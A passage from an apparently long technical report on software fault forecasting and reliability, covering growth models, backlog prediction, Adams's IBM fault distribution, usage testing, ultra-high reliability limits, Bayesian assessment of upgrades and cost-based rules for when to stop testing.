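| Same number of faults per hour as in weeks 6–10 | 7% |
| Exponential curve, maximum likelihood | 6% |

The exponential curve did only slightly better than a straight line here. One release cannot show how the 60 would have turned out, but it is hard to judge a gain of three or four percentage points over a growth curve without knowing how well a straight line would have done.

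The artificial histories used to train the network all level off at a fixed total, like the curves that generated them, so none represents a project in which programmers add code halfway through. The network's advantage probably comes from averaging over many plausible curves instead of relying on one, which helps when data are scarce but not when the total number of faults grows.

### The next few weeks

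Staron and Meding worked on short-range forecasts at Ericsson between about 2008 and 2010. They first tried growth models on faults reported after release, but the predicted pattern differed markedly from the real one. They then compared several ways to forecast how many faults staff would report in the following week of a large project. Anioła, Pandey and colleagues, in *Defect Backlog Size Prediction for Open-Source Projects*, list the results:

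| Forecast of next week's reports at Ericsson | Average error |
|---|---|
| Experts' estimates from historical data | 375% |
| Regression on test progress, best statistical version | 58% |
| Regression on project milestones | 52% |
| Average of the last three weeks | 38% |
| Average of the last two weeks | 34% |
| Regression on test measures that experts chose | 28% |

The errors are percentages of the actual number of reports, so forecasting ten in a week that had two counts as a 400% error. A handful of weeks with few reports may explain much of the experts' result. A simple average beat both purely statistical regressions, but none of the methods was accurate enough for Ericsson.

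The company then switched to forecasting its backlog, the number of reported faults not yet resolved. The method takes the current backlog, adds the average number of new reports per week over the last three weeks and subtracts the average number resolved. It had an error of 16%. A backlog changes slowly and is easier to predict than the number of new reports, so this result does not mean that the new method was twice as good as a two-week average.

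Anioła and colleagues repeated the test in 2023 on 20 open-source projects, including Firefox, parts of the Linux kernel and several office programs. They compared Ericsson's method with exponential smoothing and with ARIMA, which combines a regression on recent values with a correction for recent errors. Compared with the naive forecast that next week's backlog will equal this week's, Ericsson's method reduced the error by 10% on average, ARIMA by 17% and exponential smoothing by 18%. The naive forecast was more accurate than all three methods for each of the three Linux kernel projects.

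One study describes its forecasts as very accurate because the error of exponential smoothing was only 0.13% to 2.28% of the average backlog. But these small percentages overstate what the method can do. Mozilla Core, the largest project, had about 29,000 open reports, and a naive forecast that assumed no change from week to week was off by an average of 111, or 0.4%. Exponential smoothing was off by 85, which is still about three quarters of the average weekly change. That may be accurate enough to decide whether to move two programmers to repairs.

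They also split each history wherever the backlog suddenly dropped, usually because someone had cleared out old reports, and averaged the errors over the pieces. A manager forecasting live would not know a clear-out was coming, so the error in practice would be somewhat larger.

*Software Security Growth Modeling* (Ozment, 2005) fitted seven growth models to 54 months of reports of security flaws in the operating system OpenBSD 2.2. The models passed applicability tests only after Ozment excluded flaws whose discovery depended on other flaws. Three were then acceptably accurate, and the Musa–Okumoto logarithmic model was the best at forecasting one step ahead. These results give some support for using growth models at short range, but they come from a single product, in a version that no longer received new features.

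#### Services that change all the time

*Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) covers software that programmers update continuously. It compares TimesFM, a general forecasting model that Google trained on web searches, Wikipedia page views and artificial data, with three simple methods. The data are seven years of monthly outages (incidents of at least medium severity) in machine-learning services with billions of users. The study used the first year of data for training and forecast one month ahead with each method. The table gives each method's average error at its best setting, relative to the error from repeating last month's number.

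| Method | Six years of forecasts | Last two years |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 19% lower | 26% lower |
| Moving average | 18% lower | 35% lower |
| Autoregression (regression on recent months) | 1% higher | 14% lower |

Over the six years, TimesFM and the moving average were both off by about 18% of an average month's outages. TimesFM did best in the second and third years, when monthly outages varied widely, and also made fewer large errors. The moving average was more accurate in the last two years, when outages had become steadier.

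TimesFM's small lead in average error also depends on using exactly seven months of past data. With six or eight months, its average error was slightly larger than a six-month moving average's. The study compares these settings on the same months it uses to measure accuracy, so a manager could not have known in advance which would be most accurate.

TimesFM had a clearer advantage when the outages were split by cause, such as faulty experiments or data migrations. Most of these causes produced no outages in most months. Over the last five years, TimesFM's average error across eight causes was about 16% lower than that of the best moving average. With tuned settings, a forecast for one cause over a whole year was within 6% of the actual figure.

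These results concern outages, which depend on operating mistakes and capacity shortages as well as faults, so they do not measure how many faults remain. They are still the closest available test of short-range forecasting on software of this kind, and a moving average of the last several months was hard to improve on.

### Old data and forecasts made in hindsight

Many of these studies share their data. John Musa published records from 16 systems in 1979, and Lyu's 1996 handbook expanded the collection to 44 data sets. Kim and colleagues drew their 60 histories from a later compilation of 127, many of which came from these older sources. Three of Tandem's four releases are among the 60, and all four are among the 50 that Ullah and colleagues used in 2013. When two studies reach the same conclusion from overlapping histories, the second adds less evidence than its size suggests. A researcher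 who knows the old histories well may also design a new method around them, even without meaning to.

Mičko and colleagues studied newer open-source projects instead, but they measured only how well the models fit the data, and the models' ranking depended on the measure of fit. Across 29 individual releases, the Yamada Rayleigh curve ranked eighth of nine by the share of variation explained, but first by a score that penalises extra parameters.

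New methods also tend to perform best in the papers that introduce them. This was true of the stability rule, the neural network, exponential smoothing for open-source backlogs and TimesFM over the full six years. Researchers have more reason to publish successes than failures, so unsuccessful forecasts like those at Ericsson and on the large commercial system are probably more common than they appear in the literature.

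Almost all published forecast errors come from tests on past data, where the outcome already exists when the researcher chooses the method, whereas a real forecast has to be made before the outcome is known. In February 2026, FIRST published its forecast of the number of new security flaws that year. By mid-November the count was already nearly 70% above the forecast, and at the autumn's pace the year would end above the upper limit of the 90% interval. Tests on earlier years would have shown much smaller errors, because those years had no comparable change in the tools used to find flaws.

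The evidence on growth curves is mostly old. Li and colleagues published in 2004, Ozment in 2005 and Ullah and colleagues in 2013 and 2015, when releases were usually months or years apart. The open-source backlog data end in January 2019. Huynh's 2026 audit examines whether analysts describe fitted curves correctly, not how well the curves forecast. The outage study appears to be the only test from 2025 or 2026 on continuously released software, and it covers neither fault counts nor the AI search tools that came later. No published error rate therefore applies directly to a product that ships every two weeks while AI tools help find its faults.

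A team can get a more relevant accuracy figure from its own records. For each past release, the analyst makes a forecast using only the data up to a chosen week, then compares it with what followed. Forecasts from the recent discovery rate and from a growth curve should be tested in the same way, with the error measured against the new faults, not the running total. The analyst has to fix the settings before looking at the later weeks. In week 13 of Release 1, for example, extending the rate of the previous five weeks (about 10.4 faults per 1,000 hours) would have predicted 26 more faults, and the exponential curve would have predicted 15. Testers found ten.

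## From remaining faults to failures in use

Even an exact forecast of how many faults remain does not determine how often a program will fail, because some faults turn up thousands of times as often as others. For example, two programs might each have 1,000 customers who run it all year while nobody repairs anything.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining faults | 5 | 200 |
| Average time for one customer to meet a given fault | 5 years | 5,000 years |
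| Failures per customer per year | 1 | 0.04 |
| Failures among all customers in the year | 1,000 | 40 |
| Different faults behind those failures | 5 | about 36 |

Program B has 40 times as many faults as program A but fails only a twenty-fifth as often. Program A's support desk receives 1,000 calls, and repairing five faults would end them. Program B's desk receives 40 calls from about 36 faults, and repairing all 36 would prevent less than a fifth of later failures. The number of remaining faults therefore predicts repair work better than it predicts harm to users.

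Rare faults still matter if there are enough of them. If each fault in program B took 200 years to turn up instead of 5,000, the program would fail as often as program A. *Research Report*, a paper on errors that surface only after release, notes that each may be improbable, but together they often cause a significant rate of failure.

### Adams's study of IBM products

Real programs contain both kinds of fault. Edward Adams of IBM measured how common each kind is in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), using several years of failure reports on nine of the company's most widely used products. He sorted the faults into eight classes by how long, on average, one customer would have to run the product to encounter a given fault. Cobb and Mills (1990) reprint the results in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*.

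| Years of use per failure | 5,000 | 1,580 | 500 | 158 | 50 | 15.8 | 5 | 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of faults | 33.4% | 28.2% | 18.7% | 10.6% | 5.2% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Share of failures | 0.8% | 2.1% | 4.4% | 7.9% | 12.3% | 18.7% | 23.7% | 30.0% |

The two most frequent classes contain 1.4% of the faults and cause 53.7% of the failures. The two rarest contain 61.6% of the faults and cause 2.9% of the failures. (Cobb and Mills label the shares of faults as shares of failures, but their own arithmetic treats them as faults.)

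The bottom row follows from the other two. In a program with 100 faults, the 0.4 faults in the most frequent class cause 0.4/1.58, or about 0.25, failures per year of use, while the 33.4 faults in the rarest class cause 33.4/5,000, or about 0.007. All eight classes together cause 0.84 failures a year, so the most frequent class causes 30% of them.

IBM could learn about a 5,000-year fault only because it had so many customers. If 5,000 customers run a product, one of them will meet such a fault about once a year. The figures for the rarest classes are the least certain, because Adams had to fit a distribution of rates to faults that hardly any customers had met. Miller's work also shows how little one can learn about such faults from a failure record.

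The nine products had very similar mixtures of faults. In every one, the class of faults that cause failures least often held between 31% and 34% of the total. But small differences in the share of faults that cause frequent failures can greatly change how often a product fails. One product had 1.1% of its faults in the most frequent class and another had 0.1%. With the same number of faults, the first would fail about three times as often as the second.

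#### Counting faults and measuring failures

Adams's distribution also shows that the two measures change differently as a product ages. Suppose a program starts with 100 faults in these proportions, and programmers fix each one perfectly as soon as any customer encounters it.

| Total use by all customers, years | 0 | 25 | 250 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults remaining | 100 | 92 | 69 | 26 |
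| Failures per year of use | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.008 |

After 25 years of total use, which 250 customers build up in about five weeks, the failure rate has dropped by three-quarters, even though more than nine-tenths of the faults remain. A manager who tracked only the number of remaining faults would miss most of this improvement.

#### Why customers should not install every repair

IBM sent out repairs for faults that some customers had run into, and other customers could install them before they had the same problem. Adams called this preventive service and asked when it was worth doing. Installing a repair takes time, and the repair may contain a mistake.

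The benefit of a repair depends on how soon the customer would otherwise have met the fault. For a customer who will run the program for another ten years, repairing a 5,000-year fault prevents 0.002 failures. If one repair in ten introduces a new fault, and new faults follow the distribution above, the repair also causes 0.1 × 0.0084 × 10, or about 0.008 failures, roughly four times as many as it prevents. Repairing a 1.58-year fault prevents about six failures, so the 0.008 it causes is negligible. On these assumptions, a repair breaks even for a fault that turns up about once in 1,200 years, and does more harm than good for the two rarest classes, which hold most of the faults.

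Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repair came from fixing a small number of frequent faults that customers found early in a product's life. Once a product had seen some hundreds of months of use, the typical customer did better to install a repair only after meeting the problem. This fits the table, where almost every fault in the two most frequent classes is gone after 25 years (300 months).

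According to Cobb and Mills, Adams also traced most failures to earlier attempts to repair something else. That would greatly strengthen the case for waiting, but in his own summary Adams says only that repairs can introduce errors and cause further problems.

The argument does not carry over to security flaws. Adams's rates measure how often customers hit a fault during ordinary work, whereas an attacker looks for the input that triggers it. Once someone has published a flaw, customers are not protected by the fact that it rarely occurred in the past.

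### Why customers of one release have different experiences

All customers of a release receive the same faults, yet some see far more failures than others. In *Predictors of Customer Perceived Software Quality*, Mockus, Zhang and Li (2005) studied defect reports, help requests and technician visits for a large telecommunications system. They found that installation timing, hardware configuration and software platform could make a customer more than 20 times as likely to see a failure.

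Adams's distribution suggests that customers can have a lower failure rate if they wait to install a program, provided that others install it first. In the example above, a customer who installs the program after the others have run it for a total of 25 years has failures at a quarter of the rate that the first customers did.

A large installation does more work per day than a small one, so it goes through unusual combinations of events sooner, as some of Tandem's customers found.

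The conditions that turn a fault into a failure, called triggers, also change as a product ages. Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, followed a large operating system for two years after its release and found that the mix of triggers shifted over that time.

#### Meeting a known fault again

Known faults can also cause failures. *Metrics of Risk Associated with Defects Rediscovery* (Miranskyy, Davison and Reesor, 2011) describes how customers keep running into faults that the supplier already knows about, because the repair is not ready or the customers have not installed it. This is a drawback of Adams's advice to wait.

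One fault in a popular function can overwhelm a support team. Some customers call because they have encountered the fault, while others read about it and ask for the repair as a precaution. Since they run different versions on different machines, each may need a separate build of the repair, which can take several days to produce and test.

Miranskyy and colleagues suggest counting the faults that customers rediscover more than d times. If a release has N known faults and each has probability P of being rediscovered that often, the expected count is NP. If the count rises from release to release while the number of customers stays the same, testers are probably neglecting functions that many people use. Miranskyy and colleagues found no standard distribution that fitted their data well, and earlier studies disagree about how often a few faults account for a very large number of calls.

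They also offer a "worst case" for the total number of rediscoveries, meant to hold in 99 cases out of 100. Their formula adds up the average rediscoveries per fault but leaves out the faults with the most, so the result is always below the average total. A manager who used it to plan staffing would have too few people. It would be safer to simulate many possible totals from the distribution and take the level that only 1% of them exceed.

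#### Faults found in testing

Contrary to what one might expect, the parts of a program in which testers found the most faults may have few failures in use. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, report a study of two releases of a large commercial system with several hundred modules. Almost all the faults that testers found were in modules that had almost no faults in operation.

*What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics*, a summary of the same study, reports that about a fifth of the modules contained 60% of the faults found in testing, and about a fifth contained 80% of those found in use. The two groups were largely different modules, and module size did not explain the concentration of faults in either.

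Fenton and Neil's explanation is that testers may have tested some modules thoroughly and others barely at all. A module with 30 faults found may have few left, while one with none found may never have been seriously tested. They could not check this because nobody had recorded how much testing each module received.

The reversal may not be general. Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013) repeated the analysis on five releases of a large telecommunications system and found that modules that were fault-prone in one test phase tended to be fault-prone in the next.

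### Tests that resemble real use

If a few faults cause most failures, testers should look for those faults first. They can do this by choosing tests at random, in proportion to how often customers will do each thing. If the hotel's staff spend 60% of their time on new bookings and 1% on refunds, 60% of the tests should be new bookings and 1% refunds. Cobb and Mills call this usage testing and compare it with coverage testing, in which testers try to run every path through the code.

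Cobb and Mills argue that coverage testing is as likely to find a rare fault as a frequent one. On Adams's distribution, the average fault found this way would cause one failure in about 118 years of use. In usage testing, the chance of finding a fault is proportional to how often it causes failures, and the average fault found would cause one failure every four years. Repairing it therefore prevents about 30 times as many failures. Cobb and Mills give a figure of 21, but their calculation leaves out the average for coverage testing.

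The advantage of usage testing is greatest at the start and shrinks as testers remove the frequent faults. It disappears if the testers are wrong about what customers will do. Usage testing is also a poor way to find a rare fault with terrible consequences.

#### Microsoft's study of Windows

A company that cannot predict how customers will use its program can give some of them an early version, called a beta, and watch how they use it. Microsoft did this for Windows and found that even beta users were a misleading guide to how customers would use it. In *Predicting the Reliability of Mass-Market Software in the Marketplace*, Xue, Li and colleagues analysed reports from more than three million machines over more than three years.

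They counted how often programs crashed or hung (stopped responding) per machine per day during the first 15 days after installation. They dropped the 1% of machines with the most failures and the 1% with the fewest, partly because some beta machines ran automated tests that failed constantly. This measure got worse in successive versions of Windows Vista, although Microsoft had made thousands of improvements in the meantime.

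The early users had simply been doing less with the system:

| Machines in the first 15 days | Vista Beta 2 | Vista after release |
|---|---|---|
| Ran 1–3 programs from outside Windows | 45% | 6% |
| Ran 10 or more | 6% | 44% |
| Ran for less than a day in total | 30% | 8% |

Microsoft could not choose its beta users, so Xue and colleagues reweighted the beta sample. They sorted machines into ten groups by the number of programs run and the total running time. They counted machines from under-represented groups more than once, until each group made up the same share of the beta sample as of real customers.

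Suppose lightly used machines crash 0.05 times a day and heavily used ones 0.20 times. If 80% of beta machines are lightly used, the beta average is 0.08 crashes a day. If only 30% of customers' machines are lightly used, the same software will average 0.155 crashes a day after release, nearly twice the beta average.

For Vista, reweighting reduced the gap between the last beta measurement and the released version from 48.5% to 21.9% for crashes and from 50.6% to 12.6% for hangs. For the later update Vista SP1, whose beta users already resembled its customers, the gap for crashes hardly changed, from 3.1% to 2.6%.

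The weights in the Vista test came from a year of data on the released version, which no one has before a release. For Windows 7, Microsoft had to take the weights from Vista SP1, which assumes that people will use the new system as they used the old one. The method also failed for Microsoft's own employees, whose machines were too uniform, and it left out anyone who gave up on the beta within 15 days.

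Xue and colleagues could do all this without estimating how many faults Windows contained. A company can avoid most of the difficulties of a fault count by measuring the failure rate directly, under conditions close to real use, but only if there are failures to measure.

### Software whose failure could kill

Even one failure of an aircraft's flight controls may be unacceptable, and the developers will already have repaired every fault they know of. Testing then produces no failures. The National Research Council notes that the simplest reliability estimate, which is based on the number of failures divided by the number of tests, gives a reliability of 100% in this case.

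A better estimate asks how high the failure rate could be without testers noticing. If a program fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in n hours is e^(−λn). When λ = 3/n, that chance is e^(−3), or about 5%. So if testers see no failures in n hours, they can say with 95% confidence that

λ ≤ 3/n

If a program runs for 1,000 hours of testing without failing, its failure rate is probably below three per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. This assumes that testers would notice every failure, that the tests resemble real use and that nobody changes the program.

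#### An even chance of doing as well again

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what such a record says about the future. Suppose an engineer starts from ignorance and treats every possible failure rate as equally plausible. After t hours without failure, high rates have become implausible, because they would probably have produced a failure by now. Averaging over the rates that are still plausible, the chance of another s hours without failure is

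t / (t + s)

| Further hours, as a multiple of t | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no failure | 99% | 91% | 50% | 9% |

Without earlier evidence of its reliability, a program that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of getting through the next year. If earlier evidence is worth b failure-free hours, a program that has run for t hours without failing has a (b + t)/(b + t + s) chance of running for another s hours without failing. For an even chance of a million more failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test, b must be 999,000, so the test supplies only a thousandth of the evidence needed. The rest has to come from elsewhere, such as the quality of the design or a mathematical proof about the code.

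#### How long a test would take

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out the testing time for a typical aviation target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. That is a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, or one failure in ten billion hours. These are the expected times to the first failure of a program that just meets the target:

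| Copies running at once | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of testing | 1.14 million | 114,000 | 11,400 | 114 |

By the 3/n rule, a program must run without failure for three times its target mean time between failures to show with 95% confidence that it meets the target.

Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. A growth curve does not help, because the analyst would have to extend it to failure rates far below any that testers had observed. Running several independently written programs and taking a majority vote does not help either. The tiny failure probability found by multiplying the programs' probabilities together is correct only if they fail independently, and in experiments different programmers' versions failed on the same inputs more often than chance would explain.

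A program on 100 million phones that are always on accumulates ten billion hours of use in about four days. But collecting hours of use for flight-control software would mean flying it with passengers on board.

### What an upgrade does to the evidence

The 3/n rule assumes that the program does not change. Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free hours restarts at zero after an upgrade, because even a small change can introduce a fault that causes frequent failures. If a company replaces its program every two weeks and 10,000 copies run around the clock, each version runs for a total of 3.36 million hours. Even if no copy fails, the rule cannot show a failure rate lower than one in 1.1 million hours.

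When software fails often enough to measure, a team can predict its reliability from the trend across versions. Cobb and Mills describe a team that runs random usage tests on each version, records the average time to failure, and predicts it for version k + 1 as A·B^(k+1), with A and B estimated from the earlier versions. B is the factor by which each round of changes lengthens the average time to failure. The prediction assumes that programmers keep improving the software at the same pace. The team can't fit a trend if no version has failed yet.

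#### Why a better program can deserve less confidence

Engineers often believe that the new version is at least as good as the old one, since they made it to correct known problems. It can therefore seem cautious to take the probability distribution that describes what they know about the old version's failure rate, apply it to the new version, and update it as the new version runs.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One* (Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2020) shows that this method is too optimistic, even when everyone is certain the new version is better.

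For example, suppose the old version is equally likely to be good, failing once in 100,000 hours, or bad, failing once in 100 hours. Programmers then revise it, which leaves the failure rate unchanged if the version was good and lowers it to once in 1,000 hours if it was bad. The new version runs for 1,000 hours without failing.

| | Old probabilities reused | Improvement taken into account |
|---|---|---|
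| Failure rate if bad | 1 in 100 hours | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| Chance that a bad version survives 1,000 hours | 0.005% | 37% |
| Chance that the version is good, after the test | 99.995% | 73% |
| Chance of another 1,000 hours without failure | 99% | 82% |

A very bad program would almost certainly have failed the test, so passing is strong evidence that the program is not very bad, but much weaker evidence that it is not moderately bad, since moderately bad programs often pass. The improvement therefore made the program's remaining weakness harder to detect.

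#### A cautious way to carry evidence over

Littlewood and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference. The engineers state only the beliefs they can defend, then look for the starting probabilities that fit those beliefs but give the lowest confidence in the program.

Suppose the old version ran for 300,000 hours without failure. By the 3/n rule, the engineers are 95% confident that its rate is at most one in 100,000 hours. They are also 90% confident that the new version is no worse. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 5% + 10%, so they can be at least 85% confident that the new version meets the same limit. In general, if the two confidences are α and φ, the result is at least

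α + φ − 1

The engineers then test the new version. Let θ be their confidence, before the test, that its rate is at most ε. After t hours without failure, their confidence that the rate is at most some higher limit p is at least

θe^(−εt) / [θe^(−εt) + (1 − θ)e^(−pt)]

This is the worst case because it assumes that a program that meets the limit ε barely meets it, and that any other program has a rate just above p, where it is hardest to detect.

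With θ = 85%, ε = 1 in 100,000 hours and p = 1 in 10,000 hours, the engineers reach 95% confidence after about 13,400 hours of failure-free testing. Without the old version's record, they would need 30,000 hours under the 3/n rule. The record cuts the testing by more than half, but only for a limit ten times weaker than the one they believed the old version met. If they set p equal to ε, the formula gives 85% confidence however long the test lasts.

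The result depends on people using both versions in the same way. It also depends on good evidence for the 90%, which might include a review of every changed line or a list of the parts that the change cannot affect. The old version's record cannot supply this evidence because it contains no information about the changes. The better the old version was, the harder it is to be sure that the new one is no worse. The sum α + φ − 1 allows for this because it does not require the two beliefs to be independent.

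Frequent upgrades reduce the confidence that earlier evidence supports. Suppose engineers begin with 95% confidence in a version and are 99% sure at each upgrade that they have made nothing worse. After a year of fortnightly upgrades, the lower bound on their confidence has fallen by 26 percentage points, to 69%, unless they have collected new evidence.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) extended this approach in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement and Statistical Evidence*. The paper also covers claims that a system's tests were harsher than its real use, which likewise require applying evidence from one setting to another. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation*, worked out how far a short period of safe driving by a self-driving car can justify a longer one. If the car's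 software changes between the two periods, its engineers also need reason to believe that the new version is no worse.

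## Deciding whether to release an upgrade

A manager with a fault forecast still has to choose a release date. More testing costs money and delays the upgrade, but faults that testers miss cost money later. Stopping rules assign a cost to both and give the point at which more testing would cost more than it saves. Dalal and McIntosh applied such a rule to the Bellcore system.

### When the next hour of testing stops paying

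Okumoto and Goel proposed the best-known rule in 1980. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, restate it with three prices. Repairing a fault costs c₁ during testing and c₂ after release, and an hour of testing costs c₃, which can include the cost of delay. If customers will use the program until time L, the expected cost of releasing it at time T is

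C(T) = c₁m(T) + c₂[m(L) − m(T)] + c₃T

One more hour of testing costs c₃. In that hour testers find m′(T) faults on average, and each one saves c₂ − c₁. Testing therefore pays until the discovery intensity falls to

r = c₃ / (c₂ − c₁)

On the exponential curve the intensity is abe^(−bT), so the best release time is

T = (1/b) ln(ab/r)

Suppose an hour of testing costs $100 and a late fix costs $50,000 more than an early one, so that r is 0.002 faults per hour. The maximum likelihood fit to Tandem's Release 1 has a = 122 and b = 1.71 × 10⁻⁴, which gives a release time of about 13,700 hours. Tandem stopped at 10,000. Other fits to the same data give later dates:

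| Release 1, r = 0.002 | Exponential, maximum likelihood | Exponential, least squares | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity at week 20, faults per 1,000 hours | 3.8 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Best release time, hours | 13,700 | 15,450 | 34,200 |
| Further weeks of testing | 9 | 13 | 58 |
| Extra cost of releasing at week 20, in late fixes | 3 | 6 | 29 |

The bottom row assumes that customers eventually run into the faults that more testing would have removed.

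The best release dates from the two exponential fits are 1,750 hours apart, but choosing between them has little effect on total cost. If the maximum likelihood curve were right, testing until 15,450 hours instead of stopping at 13,700 would add only half the cost of one late fix, because near the best date an extra hour of testing saves almost as much as it costs. Choosing the wrong kind of curve costs much more, and the logarithmic curve fits the 20 weeks of data slightly better than the exponential one.

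The last weeks of testing produced too few faults to measure a rate. Testers found two in the last 1,436 hours, or 1.4 per 1,000 hours. That is below the limit of 2, so a manager who looked only at those weeks and ignored the curves would have released the upgrade at once. Customers went on to find 34 more faults in a year.

The release date also depends heavily on the costs. If a late fix costs only $25,000 more than an early one, the maximum likelihood date moves from 13,700 hours to 9,660, which Tandem had already passed. Each halving of the extra cost makes the date about 4,050 hours earlier.

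If r is above the starting intensity, ab, the formula gives a testing time of zero. If the calculated date lies beyond L, the best policy is never to release the program. The rule also assigns the same cost to every fault that appears during the program's life, so it recommends too much testing for a release that few customers will use, such as Tandem's Release 2.

### A rule that uses the number of faults found

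Dalal and Mallows published a rule in 1988 that uses the running total of faults found and needs no separate estimate of the final total. Höhle explains the rule and tries it out in *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* Let k be the number of faults found by day t, μ the detection rate per day, f the cost of a day of testing and c the extra cost of a late fix.

By day t, each fault has had a chance of 1 − e^(−μt) of turning up. If testers have found k, the number still hidden is therefore about

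k / (e^(μt) − 1)

Each hidden fault has a chance of about μ of turning up the next day, so another day of testing should save cμk/(e^(μt) − 1). Testing stops paying when that saving falls to f. Rearranging gives the rule, which is to stop as soon as

(f/c) × (e^(μt) − 1)/μ ≥ k

The left side grows faster and faster while k levels off, so the two sides eventually meet. Dalal and Mallows treat the total number of faults as random and show that its exact distribution matters little if there are many faults.

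Höhle simulated a program with 1,250 faults and a detection rate of 0.02 per day, then estimated the rate from the simulated data as 0.0192. In the first case, a day of testing costs as much as the extra cost of five late fixes, so f/c = 5. On day 82 the left side is 5 × 199 = 995, and testers have found 989 faults, so testing stops. If late fixes are five times as expensive, f/c = 1, and the same formula gives a much later date:

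| | f/c = 5 | f/c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Day on which testing stops | 82 | about 166 |
| Faults found | 989 | about 1,198 |
| Faults remaining | about 261 | about 52 |

The expected number of faults remaining when testing stops is f/(cμ), which does not depend on how many faults the program had at the start. A program that started with 2,500 faults would also be released with about 261 remaining, but on day 118 instead of day 82.

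The close match between the estimate of 261 faults and the true number is weak evidence for the rule, because Höhle generated the data from the model that the rule assumes. The estimate of μ also used data from the whole simulated test period, including days after day 82.

A team that uses the wrong value of μ stops testing on the wrong day and misjudges how many faults remain. In Höhle's example with f/c = 5, a team that believed μ was 0.025 would stop on day 69 and expect 200 remaining faults when there were about 333. A team that believed μ was 0.015 would stop on day 95 and expect 333 when there were about 202.

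#### When the detection rate is unknown

*Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990) says a company can treat μ as known when testing is a continuing activity in which the same groups develop and test modules of similar design. Tandem came close to these conditions, yet its detection rate more than doubled between Releases 2 and 3.

For other cases, Dalal and Mallows (1990) offer two variants of the rule. The first assumes that the rate is constant but unknown, and the team updates its estimate as faults come in. The team can also include results from related projects and its own judgement. The second assumes that the rate changes smoothly over time, and the team uses the current rate. A test manager can draw the plots for both by hand. The second variant suits testers who gradually get better at their work, but not a sudden change such as the introduction of a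 new AI search tool.

#### Who can know the extra cost of a late fix

A supplier that pays both its testers and its field engineers can estimate part of c from its own accounts. Customers' losses are harder to include. Dalal and Mallows count customer dissatisfaction as a cost of releasing and lost business as a cost of continuing to test, but no invoice gives the amount of either. A volunteer who gives software away may have no c to estimate. Höhle asks whether c is above zero for a free package that nobody may ever use, since releasing it is a good way to find out whether anyone needs it.

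An average c also hides large differences between faults, since one late fix may follow a thousand support calls and another may follow none.

If nobody can estimate c, the extra cost of a late fix, a manager can instead calculate the value of c that would justify a given stopping time. Stopping Release 1 at 10,000 hours was the right choice if c equalled one divided by the discovery intensity at that point, which is between 180 and 265 hours of testing on the three curves above. Most managers will find it easier to judge whether 200 hours is too high or too low than to estimate c from scratch.

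*Buying with Exact Confidence* (Dalal and Mallows, 1992) gives a stopping rule that does not use costs. The customer chooses a number of faults, m, and a confidence level, and testing stops when the probability that no more than m faults remain is exactly that level. The rule still requires the distribution of discovery times. Guarantees of this kind take a lot of testing. In Höhle's example, with μ = 0.02, it would take about 266 days to be 95% sure that no more than ten of the 1,250 faults remained.

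### Comparing the upgrade with the version in use

These rules treat every release as a program's first. An upgrade replaces a version that people already use, and that version keeps failing while testers work on the new one, so the manager has to choose between two versions that both have faults.

The manager can account for the old version's faults by adding their hourly cost to the cost of testing. If delaying the upgrade costs Tandem's customers $100 an hour, r doubles to 0.004 and the release moves earlier, to 9,660 hours, just as it would if a late fix cost half as much. At about $940 an hour, the formula gives a testing time of zero. That result should not be taken literally, because c covers only the price of a repair, not the damage an untested upgrade could do.

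Awasthi and Chaudhary make a related change. They assign a separate cost to faults that people report in the previous version while programmers work on the next one, since many of these faults also exist in the new code.

The manager should compare failure rates, not numbers of faults. In the earlier program with Adams's mixture of faults, after 25 years of total use, an upgrade that adds ten faults with the original code's mixture of rates raises the number of faults by 11% but the failure rate by 40%. The failure rate rises more because the added faults include frequent ones, of a kind already found and fixed in the old code through customer use. After 250 years of use, the same ten faults would more than double the failure rate. The longer a version has run well, the more benefit an upgrade must offer to justify replacing it.

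Security flaws are an exception, as they are to Adams's advice about repairs. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes several bugs that researchers found in 2024 in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Nobody could exploit the bugs then, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 a security company, Calif, used AI to help build working attacks.

PHP's developers released an emergency update on 21 October. Krebs (2026) reports that attackers were already using the flaws that day and that some government websites went offline (*Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*). InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the update. Whittaker judges that website owners largely averted a wave of mass hacking. For a site running PHP that week, delaying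 the upgrade for more testing would have been hard to justify.

A team usually has options between installing an untested upgrade and doing nothing. It can add the repair to the old version and leave the new features for later, or switch off the vulnerable part until the repair is ready.

### Faster updates in 2026

Managers have had to make this comparison every few weeks because of the surge in security flaws found with AI tools. Canonical, which makes the Linux-based operating system Ubuntu, has changed its timetable more than once. It explained in its *Ubuntu Kernel 4/2 SRU Cycle Announcement* that urgent fixes and failed tests kept interrupting its three-week cycle for the kernel, the core of the system. It moved to a four-week cycle with an extra security release in the middle.

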